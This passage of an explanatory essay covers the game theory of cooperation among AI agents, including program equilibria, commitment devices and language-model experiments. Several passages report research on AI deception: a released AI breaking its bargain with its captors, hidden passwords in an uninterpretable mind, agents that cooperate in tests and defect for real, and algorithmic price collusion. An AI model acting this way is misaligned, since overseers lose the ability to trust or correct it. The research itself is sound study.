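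The reason is how many mistakes it takes to leave each state. Take 100 agents with $\delta$ at 0.6. If all of them use grim trigger, about 34 must switch by accident at roughly the same time before always defecting becomes the better reply. If all of them defect, about 67 must switch before grim trigger does. When accidents are rare and independent, 34 at once is far more likely than 67, so the population is much more likely to move from cooperation to defection than back. At $\delta = 0.9$ the numbers are about 89 and 12, and the population spends nearly all its time cooperating. In these results, the population spends most of its time on the safer strategy, which is defection only when the chance of meeting again is low.

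The waiting times make the theorems hard to use for prediction. If each of the 100 agents makes a mistake once in a hundred rounds, the chance that 34 do so in the same round is less than one in $10^{40}$. A large population could stay where it started for longer than the universe has existed. The results also depend on how mistakes happen. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that the risk-dominant convention is selected on any network of interactions if all mistakes are equally likely. But as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) discusses, almost any outcome can be selected if the rate of mistakes is allowed to vary with the state of the population.

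Deliberate departures can even favour conventions that are both unequal and inefficient. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) modelled an elite and a larger subordinate class whose members sometimes depart from the existing convention on purpose. If enough of the departures are deliberate and the subordinate class is large enough, the unequal convention can persist for long periods even though it is neither efficient nor risk-dominant. One reason is that the share of a group that must depart from a convention to overturn it is the same whatever the group's size, and that share of a large group rarely does so at the same time.

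Other evolutionary models select efficient equilibria. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin's *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (1990) assumes that players care only about their long-run average payoff, use strategies of limited complexity and occasionally make mistakes. Under these assumptions, only cooperative populations in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can resist every small group of newcomers. If everyone defects, newcomers can identify one another by a short sequence of unusual moves and then cooperate. These moves barely reduce the newcomers' long-run average payoff. The existing players can't punish the sequence severely without hurting themselves, because some of them will produce it by accident.

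Arthur Robson gave this mechanism its best-known form, the secret handshake, in 1990. In his model, a few newcomers with a visible mark enter a population that always defects. They cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the newcomers get 1 against the existing players, the same as those players get against one another, and 2 among themselves, so they spread. Cheats can then copy the mark, defect and collect 3, and cooperation collapses. Repetition removes that temptation. With $\delta$ at 0.6, marked players who use grim trigger with each other get 5, while a cheat gets 4.5.

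Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson reached a similar conclusion in 1992 with players that are finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. If two machines earn the same payoff, selection favors the simpler one. Machines therefore lose any states they don't use, including those that would let them punish strangers, so newcomers that recognize each other by a handshake can invade the population. The populations that survive are the ones with the highest total payoff.

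The difference depends on whether the agents who leave a bad norm can find one another. In the models of Kandori and colleagues and of Young, agents leave independently and by accident, so an agent who tries cooperation mostly meets defectors. With a handshake, agents who want to cooperate do so only with each other and lose nothing against the rest. Grim trigger also contains a kind of handshake, because it cooperates in the first round to see what the other agent does, but it loses a point whenever the other is a defector. That loss is why $p^*$ is two thirds at $\delta = 0.6$. If agents could signal without losing points, a handful of cooperators would be enough. A handful would also be enough if agents were extremely patient, because one lost point matters little over a very long relationship.

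AI systems might be able to signal more easily and reliably than people can, which is a reason to expect efficient norms among them. But an imitator could copy a signal, and the handshake theorems assume that existing agents are not especially hostile to the signal. They also assume that agents can invent new strategies. If the set of available strategies is fixed and contains no handshake, agents that use one never appear.

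Mistakes also affect which forms of cooperation can last. One slip makes two grim-trigger players defect forever, and *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) shows that, because grim trigger never forgives, populations that start near it do not reliably converge on it. Win-stay-lose-shift does better under certain conditions. With the payoffs here, it repeats its last action after getting 2 or 3 points and switches after getting 0 or 1, so two such players return to cooperation soon after a slip. It would still fail in this game, because a player who deliberately defects gains one point immediately and loses only one point in the next round, if there is one.

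*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for populations in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. As the available strategies become more complex and the players more patient, the share of starting populations that end in constant defection shrinks towards zero. The paper adds that in practice such complex strategies may be unrealistic and take too much computation to learn. The theorem covers only the limit of complexity and patience, though capable AI systems might come closer to that limit than people can.

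### Learners with almost the same goals

Agents can learn a bad norm even if they aren't very different. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Both agents care about the quality of the service, but the one that chose the lower number gets a bonus of 4, which they split equally if they tie.

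If both choose 7, each gets 9. If one then switches to 6, it gets 6 plus the whole bonus, for a total of 10, and the other gets only 6. The other does better by undercutting in turn, and the incentive to undercut remains until both choose 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld state that typical learning algorithms that consider only their own payoff would converge to this outcome, which is the worst one for the people who use the service.

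The same unravelling happens if the bonus stays at 4 but the scale runs to 1,000 instead of 7, even though the agents then agree about almost everything that matters to them. The example concerns a game played once, so repetition could add better equilibria.

Both agents would gain from a rule that abolished the bonus, because they could then choose 7 and get 7 each instead of 2. An algorithm that only adjusts its own quality in response to its own reward won't find that rule however long it trains, because proposing a rule isn't one of its actions. Intelligence might let an agent recognise the pattern, but the agent would also need some means of changing the game, which intelligence doesn't guarantee.

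Simple learners can also do well for themselves. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding and punishing each other. This is cooperation among the sellers, but their customers pay higher prices.

### Training agents to beat each other

The learners discussed so far cared only about their own payoffs. Clifton and colleagues' warning about spite applies when developers instead select agents that beat others.

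In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld describes a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which players sometimes get a chance to remove 100 points from an opponent's score without losing any points or being caught. A player who only wants points has no reason to do this, but a player who wants to rank highly always should, and should even give up a few points of its own for the chance, because the opponent may fall below it in the rankings.

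The effect on cooperation is easy to calculate for one way of scoring. Suppose a player's score is its own total minus a fraction $s$ of its opponent's. Grim trigger then supports cooperation only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{1+2s}{2+s}.$$

With $s = 0$ the threshold is the usual 1/2. In a round-robin tournament where each player's score is its own total minus the average of the others', $s$ is 1 with two players, and no continuation probability below 1 is enough. With three players, $s$ is 1/2 and the threshold is 0.8. With eleven, the threshold is about 0.57. Oesterheld similarly argues that when players are ranked, the incentive to harm a randomly chosen opponent shrinks as the field grows, but can return if only two players have a realistic chance of winning. He guesses that this incentive has been fairly insignificant in existing Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt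 an opponent at little loss to oneself.

A ranking incentive is more worrying if an agent keeps it after training. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. They name selection on relative performance as one possible source of spite. They also suggest that spite might persist because it makes threats believable, or arise because an AI learns from people who take revenge even when they gain nothing from it.

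Training that succeeds in producing cooperation could leave a similar problem. If agents learn to cooperate under the threat of grim retaliation, they never carry out the threat, so training never reveals how destructive it would be. Macé and colleagues point out that nothing then selects against excessive punishment. The agents would look perfectly cooperative until something outside their training, perhaps a single misunderstanding, triggered the retaliation.

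Evolution can also reward spite when nobody is ranking individuals. According to *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (2023), Forber and Smead found in 2014 that raising the benefits of prosocial behaviour can give spiteful individuals a larger relative advantage. In a small population, a lone individual who never helps meets only helpers, while each helper sometimes meets the non-helper, so larger benefits can widen the gap between them. The 2023 paper describes a partial way to avoid this effect, in which costs and benefits depend on how individuals' actions combine.

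Developers can reduce these pressures fairly simply. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting agents on absolute performance. Oesterheld suggests splitting a tournament into two groups, so that each agent plays only against the other group and competes for rank only within its own. Organisers then have fewer opponents against which to judge each agent. Rivals might offer worse terms to an AI they believe is less spiteful, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. They aren't confident that changes to training would reliably reduce spite in an AI whose goals had already gone wrong.

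### A folk theorem for language models

A few large language models (LLMs) advising many clients, both people and programs, create a new kind of repeated game. Shaki and colleagues analyse it in *Who Is Really Playing?*, which first appeared as *Sustaining Cooperation in Populations Guided by AI*. In their model, the LLMs are the players. Each LLM advises a known share of the clients in each role of a game, the clients follow the advice, and the LLM's payoff is the total of its clients' payoffs.

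Even without repetition, this arrangement can produce cooperation if the same LLM advises clients in more than one role. In one example, a large LLM advises 90% of the clients on each side of a Prisoner's Dilemma and a small one advises the rest. Most of the large LLM's clients meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate, while the small LLM tells its clients to defect. With the payoffs used here, the large LLM's clients would average 1.8 and the small one's 2.8. If no LLM advises more than one role, the equilibria are the same as in the original game.

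Shaki and colleagues prove that patient LLMs in a repeated game can sustain payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible combination that gives each LLM more than the minimum the others could force on it. They do this in an approximate equilibrium, where no LLM can gain more than a chosen small amount by deviating.

The difficult part of the proof is working out whom to punish, because each LLM sees what its clients' opponents did but not who advised them. Shaki and colleagues imagine a heist by a planner, a burglar and a driver, each of whom must name one of the others to investigators. If each is named once, all go free. If two name the same person, that person pays a fine and the other two get a reward. Three LLMs each advise 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the others. They agree that planners will name burglars, burglars will name drivers and drivers will name planners.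 If 1% too many burglars then name planners, any of the three LLMs could be responsible.

The solution is to review the LLMs one at a time. The LLM under review makes test deviations at times the others can't predict. If another LLM is cheating often enough to matter, some of its deviations will coincide with a test, and the combined change will be larger than the LLM under review could have caused alone. The others then clear the LLM under review and move on to the next. If deviations occur too often but the change is never larger than the LLM under review could have caused alone, the others punish it for a set period.

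The theorem shows that cooperation can still be possible when advice is hidden. It doesn't show that LLMs would cooperate, and Shaki and colleagues say it describes a possible future rather than current systems. It assumes that clients follow their LLM's advice and don't choose their LLM in response to it, that everyone knows the LLMs' shares, and that each LLM pursues its clients' total payoff. The LLMs must also all follow the same elaborate review procedure, and the proof doesn't explain how they would agree on it. Like the original folk theorem, the theorem also allows outcomes in which each LLM gets barely more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

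### Different optimizers and different norms

Even identical learning processes can reach different norms from different starting points. Suppose two populations choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, and gradually adopt whichever is earning more. With $\delta$ at 0.6, a population that starts with 70% playing grim trigger moves to full cooperation, while one that starts with 60% moves to full defection. Agents who could recognise fellow cooperators might escape defection, while agents selected for outranking each other might stay in it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations by Willis and colleagues in which strategies written by LLMs sustained cooperation or aggression depending on the model and the mix of agents.

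In most of these models, cooperation is more likely when players have a high chance of meeting again, and many AI systems may deal with each other indefinitely. This is a good reason to expect some cooperation among them, but not to expect the same norm everywhere, as with the side of the road. Suppose Row comes from a population that uses the schedule giving Row 2.4 and Column 1.2, while Column comes from one that cooperates in every round. Both norms are efficient, but when Row defects in the fourth round, as its norm prescribes, Column treats this as a breach and retaliates. If both use grim trigger, they then defect for the rest of the game.

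## Cooperation in a single encounter

Two AI systems that meet only once, and whose behaviour nobody else will hear about, cannot be punished later for defecting, so in the standard analysis both defect. An agent might still cooperate because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice, or because both agents have already committed to cooperating in a way that each can check.

### Reasoning about a near-copy

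In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later version of the argument by J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students who must get the same answer because they are doing the same sum. Since the players must likewise make the same choice, each can ignore the outcomes where only one cooperates and choose between 2 points each for cooperating and 1 point each for defecting. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality in 1983.

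People seldom meet anyone nearly identical to themselves, but copying software is routine. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may use copies or near-copies of the same agent to act for them, and that two systems may be trained with the same learning algorithm on much the same data.

Near-copies will sometimes choose differently. Let $p$ be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. An agent that cooperates then expects $2p$, and one that defects expects $p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$. Cooperating is better if

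$$2p > 3 - 2p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

An agent that calculates like this treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's, as in evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and Row's choice doesn't cause Column's. Defecting earns one point more whatever Column does, so a causal reasoner defects at every value of $p$, even against an exact copy of itself, and the two copies get 1 point each.

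The threshold of 3/4 applies to how strongly the two choices are linked, not to how often the other agent cooperates. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability $a$ if this agent cooperates and $b$ if this agent defects. The expected payoff is $2a$ for cooperating and $3b + (1-b) = 1 + 2b$ for defecting, so this agent cooperates only if $a - b$ is more than one half. If the other agent cooperates 90% of the time whatever this agent does, $a - b$ is zero, and an evidential reasoner defects too.

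### Where similarity runs out

The economist Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who don't reason as it does. Otherwise it resembles the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play would have won if his opponents had played correctly. Binmore thought that rational behaviour should include exploiting bad play. His objection matters most for AI systems that different developers have built in different ways. Two such systems could be equally capable and still use unrelated reasoning, in which case neither could infer much about the other's choice from its own.

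The argument also requires both agents to face the same choice. If one agent sets a price and the other decides how much to buy, their choices differ even if both run identical code. Matching can also give a poor result in symmetrical games. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes a game in which each player fights or relinquishes. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, both get nothing. Two copies that always match get at most 2 each, by fighting. If each secretly tosses its own coin, weighted to make it fight five times in eight (the best weighting), each averages 3.125. A single fair toss that both could see, deciding which one fights, would give them an average of 5 each, but they would need a way to hold the loser to the result.

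Greater capability might not lead agents to reason evidentially. Philosophers have disagreed about evidential and causal decision theory since Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict between them in 1969. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common type of reward learner behaved more like a causal reasoner, and other work describing learning methods that produce something closer to evidential behaviour. So the training method may determine which way an agent reasons. Competition also won't necessarily favour a theory that succeeds by its own standard. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes this point about theories that recommend cooperating with copies, because following them need not help an agent acquire more resources.

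Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed a third theory, functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Under this theory, too, an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal argues that the theory is wrong and explains why it has gained little support in academic philosophy.

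### Why the argument need not protect people

Soares rejects some people's hope that an AI reasoning in this way would treat its makers well by keeping a bargain they would have wanted to strike. An AI that wants paperclips cooperates with a copy of itself because that gets it more paperclips, but it defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it because the rock will not respond to either choice.

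He imagines people who hold such an AI in a sealed computer and are willing to release it in exchange for half of everything it could reach. Once free, the AI can keep the bargain or take everything. Let $h$ be the probability that these people release an AI that would keep the bargain, and $k$ the probability that they release one that would break it. The AI's expected share is $h/2$ if it would keep the bargain and $k$ if it would break it, so it does better as the kind that keeps the bargain only if $h > 2k$. If people can't tell the two kinds apart, they will release both equally often, so intending to break the bargain won't reduce an AI's chance of release.

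A trustworthy AI would want people to be able to understand it, but an untrustworthy one would want even more to look understandable. Soares thinks that people who could reliably detect this pretense would know enough to build an AI that treated them well without any bargain.

Asking for less makes the condition easier to meet. If the people want only 1%, an AI does better by keeping the bargain when $0.99h > k$, so the people need to be only slightly better than chance at telling the AIs apart. Soares replies that a vastly more capable AI could study how the people made their decision and become almost certain that it never depended on what the AI would do. He acknowledges that this is a guess. His argument covers only AIs that don't care about people, but it shows how premise 6 could fail for them even if they cooperated well with one another, because they could read one another and people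 could not read them.

### Programs that read each other

Agents don't need an unusual theory of choice to cooperate if they can make binding commitments that others can see. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

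The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. (A program can reproduce its own text, so the comparison isn't circular.) Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described this program in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz built a general theory around it in 2004. If Column submits it, Row gets 2 by submitting it as well. Column's program will defect against any other program, so Row would get at most 1 by submitting something else. The same holds for Column, so neither can gain by changing programs.

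Both players can be ordinary causal reasoners, since Row's choice of program causes Column's program to act differently. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because no program can get a payoff above 1 against a constant defector. Readable code, like repetition, makes cooperation possible, but players must still choose among equilibria.

The exact-copy program is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the same test in another programming language, both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld's two charitable funds would have this problem, since each fund's AI would probably contain code for its own causes. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A player could list other programs to cooperate with, but somebody would have to find and approve each one in advance.

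### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, however that program is written. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. If the system of arithmetic it uses proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and that without a hint all of them got it wrong at first. Let $C$ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let $\Box C$ mean that $C$ has a proof.

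1. If $C$ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes $C$ true. So $\Box C \to C$.
2. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove $\Box C \to C$.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove $\Box C \to C$ can also prove $C$.
4. So $C$ has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

This version of FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch proved that the result still holds if each program looks only at proofs up to a fixed length, as long as the limit is high enough. His theorem also covers two different programs, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

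FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so its owner gets 2 instead of the 3 it could have had by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. It has cooperative skill without a cooperative disposition, and treats unconditional cooperators as Soares expects a paperclip maximiser to.

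Proving what the other agent will do is much harder if it is a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about such a program's output may be difficult or even impossible. Without a proof that the network would cooperate, FairBot would defect, even if the network would have cooperated.

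### Cooperation by simulation

A program can run an opaque program without understanding it. But if two programs each start by simulating the other, the simulations nest forever and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both programs always cooperate.

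This is an equilibrium if $\epsilon \le 1/2$. A constant defector meets cooperation with probability $\epsilon$ and defection otherwise, so its expected payoff is $3\epsilon + (1 - \epsilon) = 1 + 2\epsilon$. For $\epsilon$ in that range, this is no more than the 2 points from cooperating. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the defector averages 1.02 points.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The programs play an imaginary repeated game in which each simulation adds a round, and another round follows with probability $1 - \epsilon$. The condition $\epsilon \le 1/2$ requires this probability to be at least one half, the same threshold as for grim trigger in the real repeated game.

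A small $\epsilon$ protects the program from defectors but lengthens the calculation. When $\epsilon$ is 1%, two of these programs run an average of 99 nested simulations before one cooperates outright. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as a weakness of the method. They would matter more if each simulation meant running a large AI system.

Programs built on different principles can cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate in every pairing, if PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with a defector. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them.

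| Program | When it cooperates | What it does to a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The other program's text is identical | Defects |
| FairBot | It can prove that the other will cooperate with it | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | It can prove this, and also that the other would defect against a constant defector | Defects |
| Oesterheld's simulating program | With probability ε, or if the simulated opponent cooperates | Cooperates |

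This is better evidence for convergence than any single equilibrium, because designers could end up cooperating without having agreed on a program. It applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is clear what counts as cooperation. In a game with several efficient outcomes, two programs could both aim for a fair deal but differ on which deal is fair.

Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation can start two more, and the number can grow without end. Simulating one opponent chosen at random limits this growth but makes it unclear who is to blame for a defection. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the first player can take 3 points from either the second or the third player and give them to the other. If the first player simulates the second and sees a defection, it can't tell whether the second defected first or was punishing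 the third.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers to synchronize their simulations. Simulating programs can then sustain the same range of payoffs as patient players in a repeated game. Without the shared sequence, they can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

### Contracts, mediators and one-sided promises

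A program that reads another program is one kind of conditional commitment, and people have long used others. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a shop that advertises a price and promises to match any competitor's. In their general model, each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program, an advertisement or a lawyer, which determines the player's action based on the other player's device.

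In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than any other choice, and if both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two players each promise to match the other's move, their promises don't determine what they will do, because they could keep them by both cooperating or by both defecting. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by requiring each commitment device to respond to the other device itself, such as the wording of an advertisement, rather than to the resulting action.

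The commitment folk theorem states that every two-player game has a set of voluntary commitment devices whose equilibria yield every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the minimum the other could force on it. "Voluntary" means that a player can decline to commit and choose an action in the original game, and the other player's device can't react to that action. In the game of fighting or relinquishing, the devices can hold a fair lottery over who relinquishes, giving each player 5 on average. Each player secretly picks 0 or 1, and the first player fights if the numbers match. If either player picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the lottery is fair, so neither player can rig it alone.

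These are the same payoffs that the folk theorem for repeated games allows, so Kalai and colleagues' theorem has the same gap. The allowed payoffs include mutual defection and the unequal pair of 2.4 for Row and 1.2 for Column, which a lottery can now produce in a single meeting. Kalai and colleagues also caution that their devices are mathematical constructions that may not be natural in real life. Some natural devices exist, but they can hurt outsiders. When every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, each shop's best policy is to charge the monopoly price, and customers pay more.

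Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a mediator, a trusted party that acts for any player who joins by handing over its move. The mediator can't force anyone to join, but it can make its action depend on who has joined. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates for both players if both join, and defects for a player who joins alone. If Column joins, Row gets 2 by joining and at most 1 by staying out. If Column stays out, Row gets the same result by joining as by defecting, so Row never loses by joining. Monderer and Tennenholtz also looked for arrangements in many-player games that would withstand groups of players deviating together, a stricter test than Nash equilibrium.

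Under a contract, each party still chooses its own move, but agrees to act in a certain way, or to pay if it doesn't, on condition that the others sign too. The payment rule from the first Prisoner's Dilemma could be a contract of this kind, with a court or some other enforcer to collect the money. Row has a reason to sign because if it refuses, Column isn't bound either, and both are back at 1 point each. Researchers have since tried both mediators and contracts on language-model agents.

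The condition that the others sign is essential. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that if players simply announce binding promises to pay each other depending on what they do, the result can be inefficient, even when everyone has full information and making promises costs nothing.

A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this happens. If a lone defector gets 3.5 points instead of 3, mutual cooperation still has the highest total, 4 points. If the two players have made promises that lead both to cooperate, they share 4 points, so at least one of them, say Row, gets no more than 2. Row could instead promise to return anything Column has promised to pay it, which cancels Column's promises, and to pay Column 1.1 if Row defects and Column cooperates. Row will then defect whatever Column does. Column gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates,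 and Row ends up with 2.4.

So no pair of promises that leads to mutual cooperation is stable in this game. Each player can use a promise to change the game in its own favour while the other's promise stays in force. A contract that lapses unless both parties accept the same terms removes that opportunity.

### Checking what the other agent will really do

Reading another player's code is useful only if that code is what runs. A player could publish FairBot but run a program that always defects. Suppose the other player cooperates with any published FairBot unless an inspection exposes it as a decoy, and that the inspection catches decoys with probability $c$ and never flags an honest program. A decoy's expected payoff is $3(1-c) + c = 3 - 2c$, while an honest FairBot gets 2. Honesty is the better strategy only if inspection catches more than half of the decoys. If the payoff from successful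 deception were larger, inspection would have to catch more.

The theorems assume that this problem is already solved. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that renegotiate bad outcomes and lists the standard model's assumptions: players can read each other's code exactly, can check whether a program follows a given template, and have agreed to take part in such a game. The paper mentions smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, as a more realistic case. A smart contract's public code is the code that runs, but it can control only what the blockchain controls. It can move a deposit automatically, but it can't stop an AI from acting outside the blockchain.

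Agents that can verify only small steps might still achieve disarmament by taking turns giving up options. The schedule for doing so must never give either player a reason to stop early, and working out whether a successful schedule exists is computationally hard in general. The problem becomes easier if players can also give up particular ways of randomising between their actions, and cooperation is then always attainable. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this approach would suit AI systems, which could take turns committing lines of code.

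Even an inspector who has the right code may miss something in it. Soares imagines an AI that puts a password in a part of its mind that people don't understand. The AI cooperates with anyone able to find the password and defects against everyone else. A superintelligent inspector would find it and cooperate safely, while human inspectors would see a system that looked mostly trustworthy. Simulation can also fail to reveal a planned defection, because an agent that can tell a test from the real encounter can cooperate in the test and defect in the real encounter. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated copy can't tell that it is in a simulation, but a developer who tests an AI system has no guarantee that the system can't recognize the test.

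Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could also describe language models whose owners write their prompts, with the prompt as the program and the model as the machine that interprets it. An opponent could read a prompt to cooperate with cooperators, but the model's behavior also depends on its weights, the numbers set in training, which the prompt doesn't reveal.

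## Language-model agents under rules that reward cooperation

Theory alone can't settle which of several stable outcomes AI systems would reach, so researchers have begun to test language models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas under four kinds of rule that allow self-interested players to cooperate. They believe theirs is the first study to compare such rules with one another.

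### The games and the rules

One game is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. Another is a small Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. If they differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so undercutting again drives both prices down to 2.

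In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally. A contributor gets back only half of its point, but everyone ends up with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In the Trust Game, an investor who has already put $1 into a business decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples the money, and its owner, who can't see the investor's decision, chooses whether to share the returns. Full cooperation gives each player $10 and mutual defection gives each $4. In all four games, defection by everyone is the only Nash equilibrium.

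The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning before answering. The prompts told each model to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players can let a mediator move for them, and its move depends on how many players do so. Under the contract rule, players give or receive points for each action if all of them have signed the contract.

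For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the models then voted for every proposal they approved of. The experimenters guaranteed that the winning mediator would act as announced and that players would make the payments in a signed contract. The experiment therefore largely assumes premises 2 and 3 (knowledge and binding) and mostly tests part of premise 4, whether agents can settle on one improvement.

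### Equal in theory

Tewolde and colleagues prove that these rules can all support the same improvements. Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and let $a$ be a combination of actions that every player prefers:

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

They state in Theorem 1 that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation each have a subgame perfect equilibrium with the payoffs $u(a)$, provided that, for repetition and reputation, the chance of another round is high enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player would gain by deviating at any point in the game, so players never rely on threats they would be unwilling to carry out.

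The proof for contracts uses a large payment $M$. Any player who plays its part in $a$ collects $M$ from each of the others, so the payments cancel out if everyone does so. If $M$ is larger than anything a player could gain by deviating, playing its part is each player's dominant strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is the payment rule described at the start, with $t = M$, and a payment of 2 points is enough. At the proposal stage, every player proposes this contract, approves only this contract, and goes back to $s^*$ under any other, so no player gains by proposing something else.

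This strategy works only if the players already expect the same contract. Tewolde and colleagues also state that it is still a subgame perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect throughout and reject any contract. For the versions of repetition and reputation they tested, in which players see only recent rounds, they prove the weaker result that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium.

### Unequal in practice

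In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The single-game columns show the average payoffs from Tewolde and colleagues, converted to this scale.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
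| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Each combination of models played only three times under each rule, so small differences between cells mean little. But the overall averages are based on more than 50,000 decisions, and the gap between reputation and contracts is far too large to be due to chance.

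One reason for the gap is that players in a repeated game still have to guess what the others will do, while a good contract removes that need. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a 0.8 chance of another round, grim trigger is worth playing if the other player is at least 25% likely to play it too, and the models mostly cooperated. In the public goods game, each player has to rely on two others. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of that game and of the Traveler's Dilemma.

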